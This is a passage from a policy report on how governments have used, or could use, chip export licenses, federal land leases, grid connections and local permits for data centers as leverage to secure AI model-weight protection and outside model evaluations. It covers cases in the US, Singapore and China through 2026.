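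Commerce could probably require tests for national security risks, so the legal limits don't explain this gap. Officials seem to have cared more about other goals. In the Emirates they wanted investment and a break with Chinese suppliers, and in China they wanted to limit the military use of American chips while letting Nvidia keep some of its sales.

### How far this leverage reaches American developers

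BIS doesn't license domestic chip sales, but it can influence who gets chips inside the United States through the terms it sets for exports. Its H200 terms required Nvidia to put American orders ahead of Chinese ones. They protected every American customer equally and required nothing from them in return. BIS could try protecting only the orders of developers that meet a security standard for their model weights. That would be legally untested, and it might not help a developer much, because Nvidia already has good commercial reasons to serve its large American customers first.

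The Diffusion Rule would have applied to American developers more directly, through its security standard for companies that build abroad. But BIS has since exempted American-owned companies from the license requirement in the five countries it added in November 2026, where the exporter only has to file reports. The government could learn from those reports where American developers keep their chips overseas, but filing them doesn't commit anyone to protect or test a model.

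Chip exports to the Gulf still require licenses, so Washington could attach safety terms to an American company's next shipment there. So far it has little to withhold. Microsoft's September 2025 licenses covered the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s, around 2% of the computing power at Abilene. A company would not accept demanding terms on its models worldwide to avoid losing so little. The threat of withholding licenses would be stronger if American developers came to depend on the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

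## Terms governments have attached to federal land

The US government can't decide who gets chips at home, but it owns land where developers could build. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to lease some of that land for frontier AI data centers. In return, companies running the centers would have had to protect model weights and cooperate with government evaluations of their models. The policy, which lasted six months, was the clearest US attempt to offer developers a scarce input in exchange for safety terms.

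### What Executive Order 14141 asked for

Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed each department to find at least three suitable sites, if possible, by the end of February 2025. The departments were to favor land near high-voltage lines with spare capacity. Companies would then bid for the sites, describing the frontier training they planned to do there and how they would keep it secure. The target was full operation by the end of 2027.

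Besides land, the winners would have gotten help with permits and power. Agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit for these sites by the end of 2025, and the Energy Department was to work with utilities on grid connections.

The lease terms were demanding:

- **Cost.** The company would pay for everything, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines and a fair market price for the land.
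- **Clean power.** It would secure enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour, so daytime solar couldn't cover the night without storage. Gas counted only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.
- **Security.** It would follow government-approved standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which explicitly covered model weights.
- **Evaluation.** It would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models for national security and other significant risks.

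The evaluation term covered models that a company ran or stored at the site as well as those it trained there. A developer that served its main model from federal land would therefore have brought that model under the agreement even if it had trained it elsewhere. According to the American Public Power Association, the evaluations would also have covered how the models could help national security.

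But a memorandum of understanding is often not legally binding. The order didn't require the tests to come before a model's release, set a standard for the model to meet or give the government power to stop a release. The security term was firmer. Within a year, the Defense Department was to write regulations, with penalties, to protect the computing hardware on its sites, and it was to review those regulations every year. That could have made it easier to add new rules to a 50-year lease.

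The order may also have put the evaluation duty on the wrong company, because the duty applied to companies that owned or operated the data center under a contract with the government. If a developer like OpenAI only rented the building, its landlord would have had to sign the memorandum, even though the landlord had no models to test. The departments could have fixed this by requiring the landlord to pass the duty on to its tenants.

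Besides its safety terms, the order would have required companies to disclose their investors, buy some American-made chips, plan to offer spare computing power to startups, and give the government access to models for national security work at market rates or better. Each of these terms would have reduced what a developer stood to gain from the site. The clean-power term would probably have reduced it the most, because it ruled out ordinary gas plants, which were often the quickest way to get power without waiting for a grid connection.

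### The order that replaced it

The departments were supposed to announce winners by June 30, 2025. On July 23, President Trump revoked the order. The Energy Department first asked for proposals at its Oak Ridge site in Tennessee that October and at Paducah, Kentucky, in November, so the duties on security and evaluation probably never appeared in a lease.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Revoking the order also removed its clauses on model weights and evaluation, which concerned neither DEI nor climate.

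The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), places very few conditions on developers. A data center that needs over 100 MW for AI can qualify for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, or if it protects national security. The help could include loans, grants, tax breaks and shorter environmental reviews. The order has no clean-power rule and doesn't require developers to secure model weights or allow evaluations. It makes military leases "subject to security and force protection considerations", which seems to refer to protecting the base rather than the AI models on it.

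Trump's order does not stop agencies from writing safety terms into leases, and the leasing statutes are broad enough to allow some. But the order made those terms harder to get. Biden had promised faster permits for federal sites. Trump directed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits "on Federal and non-Federal lands", so a developer could get much of the same help on private land without signing a federal lease.

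### Who got the sites and what they promised

By December 2026 the government had chosen companies for several sites, but none of the sites appears to be running yet.

| Site | Company chosen | Last reported stage | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | SB Energy | Completing the lease, August 2026 | First 800 MW in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield and NextEra | Completing the lease, August 2026 | Construction finished in 2031 |
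| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | Chosen for lease talks, July 2026 | – |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy) | None | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 | – |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | Conditional selection, March 2026 | Initial operation by fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | Conditional selection, March 2026 | Initial operation by 2029 |
| Three bases in Alaska (Air Force) | – | Proposals due June 2026 | – |

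The most important site for frontier AI is Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, plans a 10 GW campus on and around it. On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced it would lease about 8 GW of IT capacity there for 20 years, partly for frontier training. In November, Pike County (2026) was still asking for public comments before a final agreement with SB Energy, and it expected construction to begin by the end of the year.

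In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing federal land to an affiliate of SB Energy and listed what it obtained in return. The company will pay for a faster cleanup of the old plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, and give $40 million to nearby communities. It will also make spare generating capacity available to the grid, and in emergencies the campus will cut its electricity use or supply backup power.

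OpenAI has made promises about electricity costs, water and jobs, and has pledged another $40 million for the community. It will report every year on hiring, community investment, water and energy use. It has published no promise for this site about protecting model weights or letting outsiders test models, the two things Biden's order would have called for. The lease could contain undisclosed security terms, but officials have promoted every other part of the deal.

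Paducah follows the same pattern. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8 GW campus that Brookfield will develop and operate. NextEra plans to build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, with surplus power going to the regional grid. The announced terms cover power supply and electricity bills. At Savannah River, Amentum is negotiating a lease for a data center with 2 GW of on-site power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

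CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports that the Army would rather be paid rent in kind, for instance with buildings, electricity or computing power, than in cash. The Air Force, by contrast, is asking for cash rent at market rates for 4,700 acres in Alaska. An agency that accepts computing power as rent could presumably also accept a security upgrade or a testing program.

According to Doran and colleagues, the Army's solicitations also include real estate terms that call for reports on the property's condition and restoration of the land when the lease ends. If the Army takes computing power as rent, it may add the usual federal contract security controls for the part it uses.

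Most of the chosen companies don't train frontier models. Carlyle is an investment firm, and CyrusOne operates data centers. Any safety terms in their leases would have to bind the developers they later rent to.

Federal deals have one advantage for enforcement. Doran and colleagues warn that companies that give the government inaccurate information can face liability under the False Claims Act or be barred from federal contracts. A developer that falsely certified its security on federal land might risk much more than one that broke a voluntary White House commitment of 2023, which carried no penalty.

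### Special Compute Zones

In early 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, IFP published the most developed plan for trading energy for security. It proposed Special Compute Zones, where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW, which IFP estimated was about 50 times the size of the largest clusters then running. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would have to invest in security strong enough to protect their most important technology from foreign governments.

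IFP also suggests putting zones outside federal land, at nuclear sites, coal plants near retirement and areas suited to geothermal power, wherever building would be quick.

IFP agreed with the idea behind Biden's order but saw three weaknesses in it. It had no full plan for permits or for the shortage of gas turbines, its clean-power rule excluded the gas plants that developers would need in the near term, and its security requirements were too weak. IFP wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and relieve the equipment shortages. President Trump's order dropped the clean-power rule and did more to speed up permits, but it also dropped the security requirements that IFP had wanted to strengthen.

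The case for the zones rests on a market failure. If a foreign government steals a powerful model, the public suffers much of the harm, but the developer pays to prevent the theft. Strong security also takes money and attention away from building better models, so a developer that pays for it alone may fall behind its competitors.

A government offer has to make up for both the cost of strong security and the business a developer loses to a rival without it. If, to use invented figures, the security costs $300 million and the lost business another $400 million, the offer has to be worth at least $700 million to the developer.

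A developer will accept the government's terms only if the offer is worth more than $700 million, whatever its rival does. Accepting costs the developer $300 million. If the rival also accepts, the developer gives up the $400 million of the rival's business that it would have won by refusing. If the rival refuses, the developer loses $400 million of its own business.

By contrast, a law that required strong security from both would cost each of them only $300 million, because neither would lose business to the other. Congress hasn't passed one, and a president may only be able to make a voluntary offer. But the example shows that such an offer has to be generous, because the $399 million that an early grid connection was worth to a 100 MW site would not be enough.

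The size of the zones gives developers more reason to accept the terms. Early power is worth more at a larger site, while the business that a developer loses to less careful rivals depends on the whole company. An offer of several gigawatts could outweigh a competitive loss that an offer of 100 MW could not. IFP also wants US intelligence agencies to help with security, because private companies lack the expertise to stop the most capable hackers. That help would make the terms easier to accept.

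IFP may underestimate how much developers would invest in security on their own. A stolen model is a commercial loss, so they have some reason to protect it even if they ignore the harm to others. The bigger problem is that security in a zone protects only the copies of the weights kept there. OpenAI plans to use several other Stargate sites, and a thief would choose the least secure one. The security commitment would have to cover every place where a developer keeps its best models, which would make it more expensive.

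Portsmouth closely resembles a Special Compute Zone without the security requirements. It is larger than 5 GW and has federal land, help with permits and government-arranged funding for gas plants. In exchange, officials publicly asked for a faster cleanup, money for the community and protection from higher electricity bills.

### Two other plans for federal land

*Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, came out a month before Biden's order. It proposes competitive leases and incentives tied to performance, and argues that AI data centers need stricter security than ordinary ones because some of their work could affect national security. It also warns that the United States will lose leverage over AI computing if developers build abroad.

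Performance incentives could suit safety terms well. An agency could lower the rent each year that a tenant passes a security audit, which would give the tenant a reason to maintain its security after signing the lease. But the rent would have to be high enough for the discount to matter, and land is a small part of a data center's cost.

The AI Now Institute would rather ban data centers on public land. If that isn't possible, it wants Congress to require that the public own them and that they serve public research. The data centers would have to run on renewable power at all hours, with no diesel generators even for backup. Local governments could reject projects that draw on local resources, and operators would have to make up for lost local taxes and report every month to a federal agency.

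AI Now's conditions offer frontier developers little in return for accepting them. OpenAI, for example, couldn't train a commercial model in a publicly owned center reserved for public research, so it would build on private land, where the conditions don't apply. The plan might do more for academic researchers than for the safety of the leading models.

AI Now is right, though, that Congress should set the terms. A president can revoke an earlier president's order in a day, as Trump did, while conditions in a statute last until Congress changes them. A developer deciding whether to spend heavily on security for a site that will open in three years would want to know that the terms will still apply. IFP's plan relies mostly on executive action, which is faster to start than legislation but easier to undo.

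### Is federal land scarce?

SB Energy's campus in Ohio is a good test because the company could choose between the federal site and the farmland beside it, and it has mostly chosen the farmland. Its federal permit filing, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes a 10 GW complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site and requests no permitting help from the Energy Department. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that SB Energy told the Securities and Exchange Commission it expects a substantial majority of the buildings to be off federal land.

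In June the company hadn't settled how to divide the campus between federal and private land, a spokesperson said (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). By August it had options to buy just over 1,000 acres, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on federal land (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*).

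Land is also too cheap to give a government much leverage, since even free land would hardly affect the developer's decision. At an assumed $20,000 an acre, 2,700 acres would cost $54 million. Building 10 GW at Abilene's cost per megawatt would cost about $260 billion, nearly 5,000 times as much.

Forster mentions some advantages of the federal site: an exemption from property tax, a history of heavy industry that might soften local opposition, and strong support from the administration. But Pike County has proposed exempting each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for fixed payments, which would reduce the tax advantage. Cleanup of radioactive and other contamination on the federal land will also continue into the next decade, which is a serious drawback.

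If the land isn't scarce, its value has to come from faster permits or existing power equipment. Faster permits are also available on neighboring private land. In June the government accepted the campus into FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews and publishes a timetable for them. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) notes that the program's project page describes buildings on private land. FAST-41 doesn't waive environmental laws, and it can't make a state agency act faster. In July, Ohio's environmental regulator found one of the project's water filings incomplete and asked for more information.

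Existing power equipment matters more, at least at first, because OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to rely largely on equipment that the utility AEP already has in the area. Those 800 MW are only about a tenth of the capacity OpenAI has leased, and the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines. The existing equipment also belongs to AEP, so the Energy Department can't withhold it from a data center on the neighboring farm.

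Other federal sites may be harder to replace. The Department of Energy says Paducah already has land, transmission capacity, water and fiber-optic connections. CoStar points out that military bases have secure perimeters and are often far from homes. Local bans could also make federal land more attractive. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that two Tennessee counties around Oak Ridge have two-year moratoriums on data centers. Those bans don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge, but if similar ones spread, a developer might pay more for a federal site exempt from them.

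The Energy Department also turned away proposals for Oak Ridge while it worked on the other leases. The communications director of its environmental management office there cited only a need to focus resources elsewhere. A landlord with more bidders than it has time for can usually ask for better terms, even if the bidders have other sites.

In Ohio, the government's most valuable contribution was money for gas plants. The Commerce Department awarded the project this funding under a trade deal with Japan, and the Energy Department puts the Japanese money at $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of generation. Nobody else was likely to offer SB Energy that much on similar terms. OpenAI hadn't yet signed as the tenant when officials announced the funding in February, but the officials could have required SB Energy, as a condition of the money, to make any frontier developer on the campus secure its model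 weights and allow outside tests.

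## Terms governments have attached to grid connections and local permits

In 2026 regulators, states and voters across the United States set new terms for data centers, mostly about who pays for electricity. Some of the terms also covered blackouts, water, noise or tax breaks. The clearest attempt to use data center construction as leverage for AI safety is a proposal in Congress, which has not become law.

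### Who pays for new lines and power plants

Many of these demands come from a fear that households are paying for equipment that data centers need. In a *Nature Energy* paper on four US grids, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated how much data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices in different places, and how much of the infrastructure cost of their growth the centers had paid.

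According to Arshad's *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (2026), data centers raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area in 2025 and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. The data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6–10% to the bill if the utility passed all of it on. Lower-income and rural households bore the greatest burden.

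The 38% figure depends on how much of each project one attributes to data centers, since a new line usually serves homes and factories too. Even if the true share was 60%, other customers still paid $3.3 billion.

That is a lot of money for households but little for the companies. Arshad cites a Citigroup projection that big technology companies will spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029. By the Cornell figures, other customers paid about $5.1 billion in 2025, and five years at that rate would be less than 1% of the projected spending. Promising to pay in full is therefore cheap for a developer, especially if it calms local opposition.

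Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI made that promise on March 4, 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation and to pay for all the equipment that delivers it. The supply must be "new or otherwise additive", as the American Public Power Association quotes the pledge, so a company can't just buy an existing plant's output and leave its neighbors short of power. According to MeriTalk, the companies also agreed to pay for the power and equipment even if they don't use them, and to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states.

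Five of the seven had also signed the White House safety commitments of July 2023. The electricity pledge is voluntary too, but it is easier to make binding because a utility can write the payments into a contract, read the meter and send a bill. Nobody had a similar way to enforce the 2023 promise to test models.

### What federal regulators asked for

FERC's June 2026 orders told six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. In the order covering PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site and connects to the high-voltage network. Any frontier training campus needs far more power than that.

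PJM had to defend or fix its rules on four subjects:

- how it handles applications and grid studies for large users;
- how it keeps the cost of upgrades from shifting to other customers, including a standard agreement for recovering the money;
- what service it offers to users that are willing to cut their demand at certain times;
- how it treats power plants built beside or close to a large user.

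In a separate report, PJM had to explain where the generation for these users would come from. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that. One utility in its region, AES Ohio, forecast that new demand would nearly triple its peak by 2032.

FERC's orders do not themselves change any grid operator's rules, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting deals that developers had already made, so the new terms will mostly bind later deals. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order doesn't settle who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

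PJM planned to cut off large electricity users during shortages if they hadn't brought new generation to match their demand. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). A demand for model tests might be harder to defend because, unlike PJM's plan, it would not be about electricity.

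The grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. If these reforms shorten the ordinary queue, governments will be able to demand less in return for a faster connection, because developers will have less need of one.

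Utilities have been setting terms without waiting for FERC. They want more money up front so that they aren't left with useless equipment if a project falls through, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). Some data centers may have to accept a provisional connection, which lets the utility interrupt their supply when the grid is strained. Developers who accept these terms are willing to give up money or uninterrupted supply to get power.

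### Delaware and its neighbors

Delaware went further than FERC. On August 26, 2026, Governor Matt Meyer signed a package of bills that took effect immediately, according to the Delaware governor's office in *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026). House Bill 445 requires large energy users to produce or secure 100% of the power they need, including a share of clean energy. Those that can't do so at once must offer a ten-year plan to get there, according to Bouthier's *Slate of energy bills get Governor Meyer's signature* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Debra Heffernan, said Delaware was the first state to enact such a requirement.

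Delaware's House Bill 233 puts large energy users in a separate rate class so that they pay the full cost of their upgrades. In an emergency, they lose power first unless they supply their own. This rule resembles the PJM plan that FERC rejected about six weeks later, but a state has more authority over retail customers than FERC does. WHYY's *Gov. Meyer signs Delaware data center legislation* (2026) also describes required cuts during peak demand. A third bill bars large energy users from tax credits for creating jobs.

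The generation rule protects other customers but reduces the state's leverage. A developer that has built a plant large enough for its whole campus needs the utility only for backup, if at all. Delaware can still refuse a permit before construction starts, but afterward it has less to threaten the developer with than a state whose utility supplies the entire site.

Delaware is also small, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look a few miles away, though it will find some of the same terms there. The Maryland governor's office says the state now requires data centers to cover the cost of their own energy infrastructure, and that the law will save residents at least $150 a year. New Jersey has also passed a law to protect other electricity customers (WHYY, *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs data center legislation*). A developer gains little by leaving Delaware to avoid paying for a substation,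 though it might leave to avoid supplying all its own power.

### Texas stops issuing permits

Texas made the strongest threat. Governor Greg Abbott said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". But by June 2026, with an election coming, he was ordering regulators to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

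On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped data centers from connecting to the grid until regulators had audited them. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, was considering requests to connect 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% came from data centers (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Many of those requests are probably duplicates or speculation. According to Foley & Lardner (2026), the pause covered every data center in the queue, whatever its size or purpose, and ERCOT halted a planning study meant to sort through the requests.

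Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, electricity and water use, progress on on-site generation, and plans to limit noise, light and traffic. They also had to name the project's owners and anyone with a controlling interest. Any project that failed to comply would not get a connection. Regulators were not told to ask which models a tenant would train or how it would protect them. Naming the owners might not reveal a tenant such as OpenAI, which leases buildings that other companies own.

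After the August order, developers' one obvious alternative was to generate their own power. Abbott blocked that on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency, which had handled the air permit for the gas plant at Abilene, to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were complete. In the earlier example of a 100 MW site, a grid connection a year early is worth $399 million to a developer that can build a gas plant and $550 million to one that can't. By stopping grid connections and permits at the same time, Texas made each approval more valuable.

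TCEQ, the Texas environmental agency, was slow to carry out Governor Abbott's order to pause data center permits. Two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The agency said it was complying (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). Two days later, news emerged that it had suspended the permits issued since the order and was shutting down its automatic filing system (Sundeen, *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*, 2026). Some approvals had probably gone through without any official making a decision. A government that wants to bargain over permits must first make sure its staff and software stop granting them.

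Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing data center permits again by November 18. The pause had lasted about eight weeks and ended two weeks after the election. The agency may have resumed reviews because the audits were far enough along, but the timing would also suit a governor who mainly wanted to reassure voters.

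Texas asked for little compared with what it was withholding. Filling out an audit costs a developer almost nothing, while a three-month delay costs a 100 MW site about $178 million in the Carnegie model. But Abbott may not have been free to ask for much more. In July the chair of the state's utility commission had asked the legislature for more authority over the industry. An order to collect information was easier to defend than one to change how developers run their business.

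### What voters turned down

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers and sided against data centers in 40. The measures varied widely (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Ohio had 21 measures. Voters there approved outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, and bans only on data centers that use more than 25 MW in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were advisory.

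A 25 MW limit still allows a building with about 8,000 chips, at Abilene's 3 kilowatts per chip. That is enough for an ordinary cloud data center but not for training a frontier model, so a partial ban can block a frontier developer as completely as a full one.

The 40 ballot results overstate how many places are closed to developers, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, and Ohio has more than 900 cities and villages. Surveys are a better guide to opinion elsewhere. Arshad reports that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in the summer of 2026 that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohio residents favored a temporary ban on new construction.

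These voters were mostly worried about water, electricity, noise and land. A developer can address some of those concerns with money or better equipment, so the voters' opposition puts a town in a fairly good position to ask for both, but gives it little reason to ask for anything else. An official who let bills rise in exchange for a promise on model testing would have a hard time explaining that at the next election.

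| Aim | What officials or voters wanted | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Payment for upgrades and new generation; separate rates | FERC's orders; the March pledge; Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey and Texas |
| Reliability | Lower use at peak times; own generation; first to lose power in an emergency | FERC's orders; Delaware |
| Water and neighbors | Reports on water, noise, light and traffic; limits on size; bans | Texas; towns in Ohio and Illinois |
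| Jobs and subsidies | No job-creation tax credits; disclosure of tax breaks | Delaware; Texas |
| AI safety | Safeguards before any new construction | A bill in Congress |

### A national halt until AI safeguards exist

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards covering AI safety and AI's effects on workers and electricity bills. Sanders has argued that a pause would give democratic institutions time to catch up with the technology.

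The case for using construction this way is reasonable. Nobody can hide a gigawatt campus, so a ban on building one is easy to enforce. A national rule also binds every developer, so no company falls behind a domestic rival by obeying it. That risk is what makes IFP's voluntary zones so expensive. A halt can also draw support that a law about model testing would never attract by itself, because many opponents of data centers are worried about their electricity bills.

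That support may not last, though, because voters angry about electricity prices could lose interest once developers pay for their own power, as seven developers have already promised to do. The safety provisions would then need support on their own merits.

A halt also would not affect computing power that already exists. Developers could keep training in finished buildings and fit them with better chips. The chips planned for Shackelford County do about two and a half times as much work per gigawatt as those at Abilene, so a developer could more than double its compute without a new site. Companies with large campuses would gain an advantage over those still waiting to build. Some of those still waiting would go abroad, but they would then need export licenses for their chips, and Washington could attach safety terms to the licenses.

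The proposed moratorium also offers developers nothing in exchange for improving their security or letting outsiders test their models, because it lasts until Congress acts. A developer could only try to end it by lobbying. That might be useful, since companies that need new sites would have a reason to support a safety law quickly, but they could just as well lobby to repeal the moratorium. A rule that let each developer build once it met a security and testing standard would give it a direct reason to comply.

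Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the chances of such a bill getting a hearing. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. President Trump, who has ordered agencies to speed up data center permits, could also veto a bill that passes.

The AI Now Institute would also restrict how data centers are used, but only those on federal land. Research in them could not support weapons, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. These conditions limit who uses AI and for what, so a model could meet all of them and still be poorly secured or untested.

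### Singapore and China

Other governments have required companies to commit to more than paying for their electricity. Singapore, which has little land and imports nearly all its energy, stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers were using about 7% of its electricity by 2020. When it lifted the pause in 2022, it invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity. Applicants had to show that their sites would use at most 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers, and the government also judged what each project would do for the economy. Singapore received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 chose four, from Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, totaling about 80 MW.

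Singapore could be selective because the companies specifically wanted to be there, near its undersea cables and customers. Many others built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were easier to get. A frontier developer choosing a training site cares much less about being close to users, so it would be more likely to choose Johor. Singapore's 80 MW is also only about a fifteenth of the Abilene campus's capacity.

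China's local governments have used cheap power to promote domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that ran on Chinese processors, while those with Nvidia chips did not qualify. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. If they need 40% more (an assumed figure), a half-price tariff makes their electricity cost 1.4 × 0.5 = 70% of that of Nvidia chips at full price.

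This is a weaker example of leverage than it looks, because China has plenty of electricity and the provinces were offering a discount on it. On the earlier estimates for Abilene, halving the price of electricity would also cut a data center's yearly cost by only about 5%. Chinese companies had other reasons to use domestic chips, including pressure from Beijing and difficulty getting Nvidia's, so the discount probably did more to lower the cost of a choice they disliked than to change their decisions.

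Both governments picked conditions they could check at the site. Singapore can compare two meter readings, and a Chinese official can look at the label on a server. A security standard for the building would also suit this kind of deal, since an inspector can examine locks, staff vetting and network connections. The electricity supplier has no way to tell whether a developer kept a promise about how a model behaves, so such a promise would be an unsuitable condition.

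### When a developer can build next door

A state acting alone can't impose terms that would cost a developer more than leaving. Suppose a developer could move its 100 MW project to a neighboring state, but the three-month delay would cost it $178 million. The developer would move if the first state demanded $250 million of security work.

If the second state asks for the same security work, moving would cost $178 million + $250 million = $428 million. The developer would then do better to stay and pay the $250 million, provided the project is still worth building. A demand from one state therefore makes it easier for a rival state to impose the same demand, whereas demands from a utility, a county and a state over one site all draw on the same gain.

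Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey, all in PJM's region, have each passed rules to keep the cost of data centers off other customers' electricity bills. Two groups that promote grid technology told FERC that PJM could host as much as 70% of future US data center development. The groups have an interest in making the strain on the grid sound severe, but if their estimate is even roughly right, a rule adopted by all of PJM's states would be hard for the industry to avoid.

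A developer can order turbines to generate power on site if a utility refuses it a connection, but there would not be enough turbines if utilities refused dozens of developers at once. According to Arshad, the insurance broker Howden estimates that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at its 2025 level. Howden thinks this is unlikely.

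When many places refuse data centers at once, this helps only governments willing to accept them on some terms. The Ohio towns that banned data centers outright have given up any chance to bargain, and places that are still open can now ask for more. The federal government could also ask for more, since it owns sites where local bans may not apply.

States would also find it harder to keep a shared rule on safety testing than one on electricity bills. A state that makes developers pay for grid upgrades protects its own residents, so it has a reason to keep the rule even if its neighbors drop theirs. Better-tested models benefit the whole country, but the state that requires the tests bears the risk of losing the jobs and tax revenue alone. Any state could drop the requirement to win the data center, and most of the added risk would fall on people in other states.

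## Timing an offer when the shortage moves

If a government spends a year preparing an offer of electricity, developers may by then be short of chips instead, and the offer will be worth much less to them. CNAS quotes Sam Altman as saying in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth".

### How long supply and policy take

C. C. Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. The largest power transformers take an average of 144 weeks to arrive, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Four years ago the wait for a transformer was about six months, according to Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026).

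Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the wait for a large gas turbine at two to three years or more, and it may be getting longer. By July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

| Kind | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Chip factory | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to ramp up |
| Supply | Large power transformer | About 2.5 years |
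| Supply | Large gas turbine | 2–3 years or more |
| Supply | US data center on grid power, from approval to first chips | About 2.5 years |
| Policy | Export rule (H200 sales to China) | About 1 month |
| Policy | Grid rules for large users | 13 months so far |
| Policy | Federal lease (Paducah) | At least 9 months |
| Policy | Law (Chip Security Act) | 9 months since committee approval, not yet passed |
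| Past terms | AI Diffusion Rule | Dropped after 4 months |
| Past terms | Biden's order on federal land | Revoked after 6 months |
| Past terms | Texas's pause on environmental permits | Ended after 2 months |

The 13 months for grid rules run from the Energy Department's proposal in October 2025 to the grid operators' filings in November 2026. More work may follow, because FERC's David LaCerte has warned that the agency will dictate solutions if the operators don't find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

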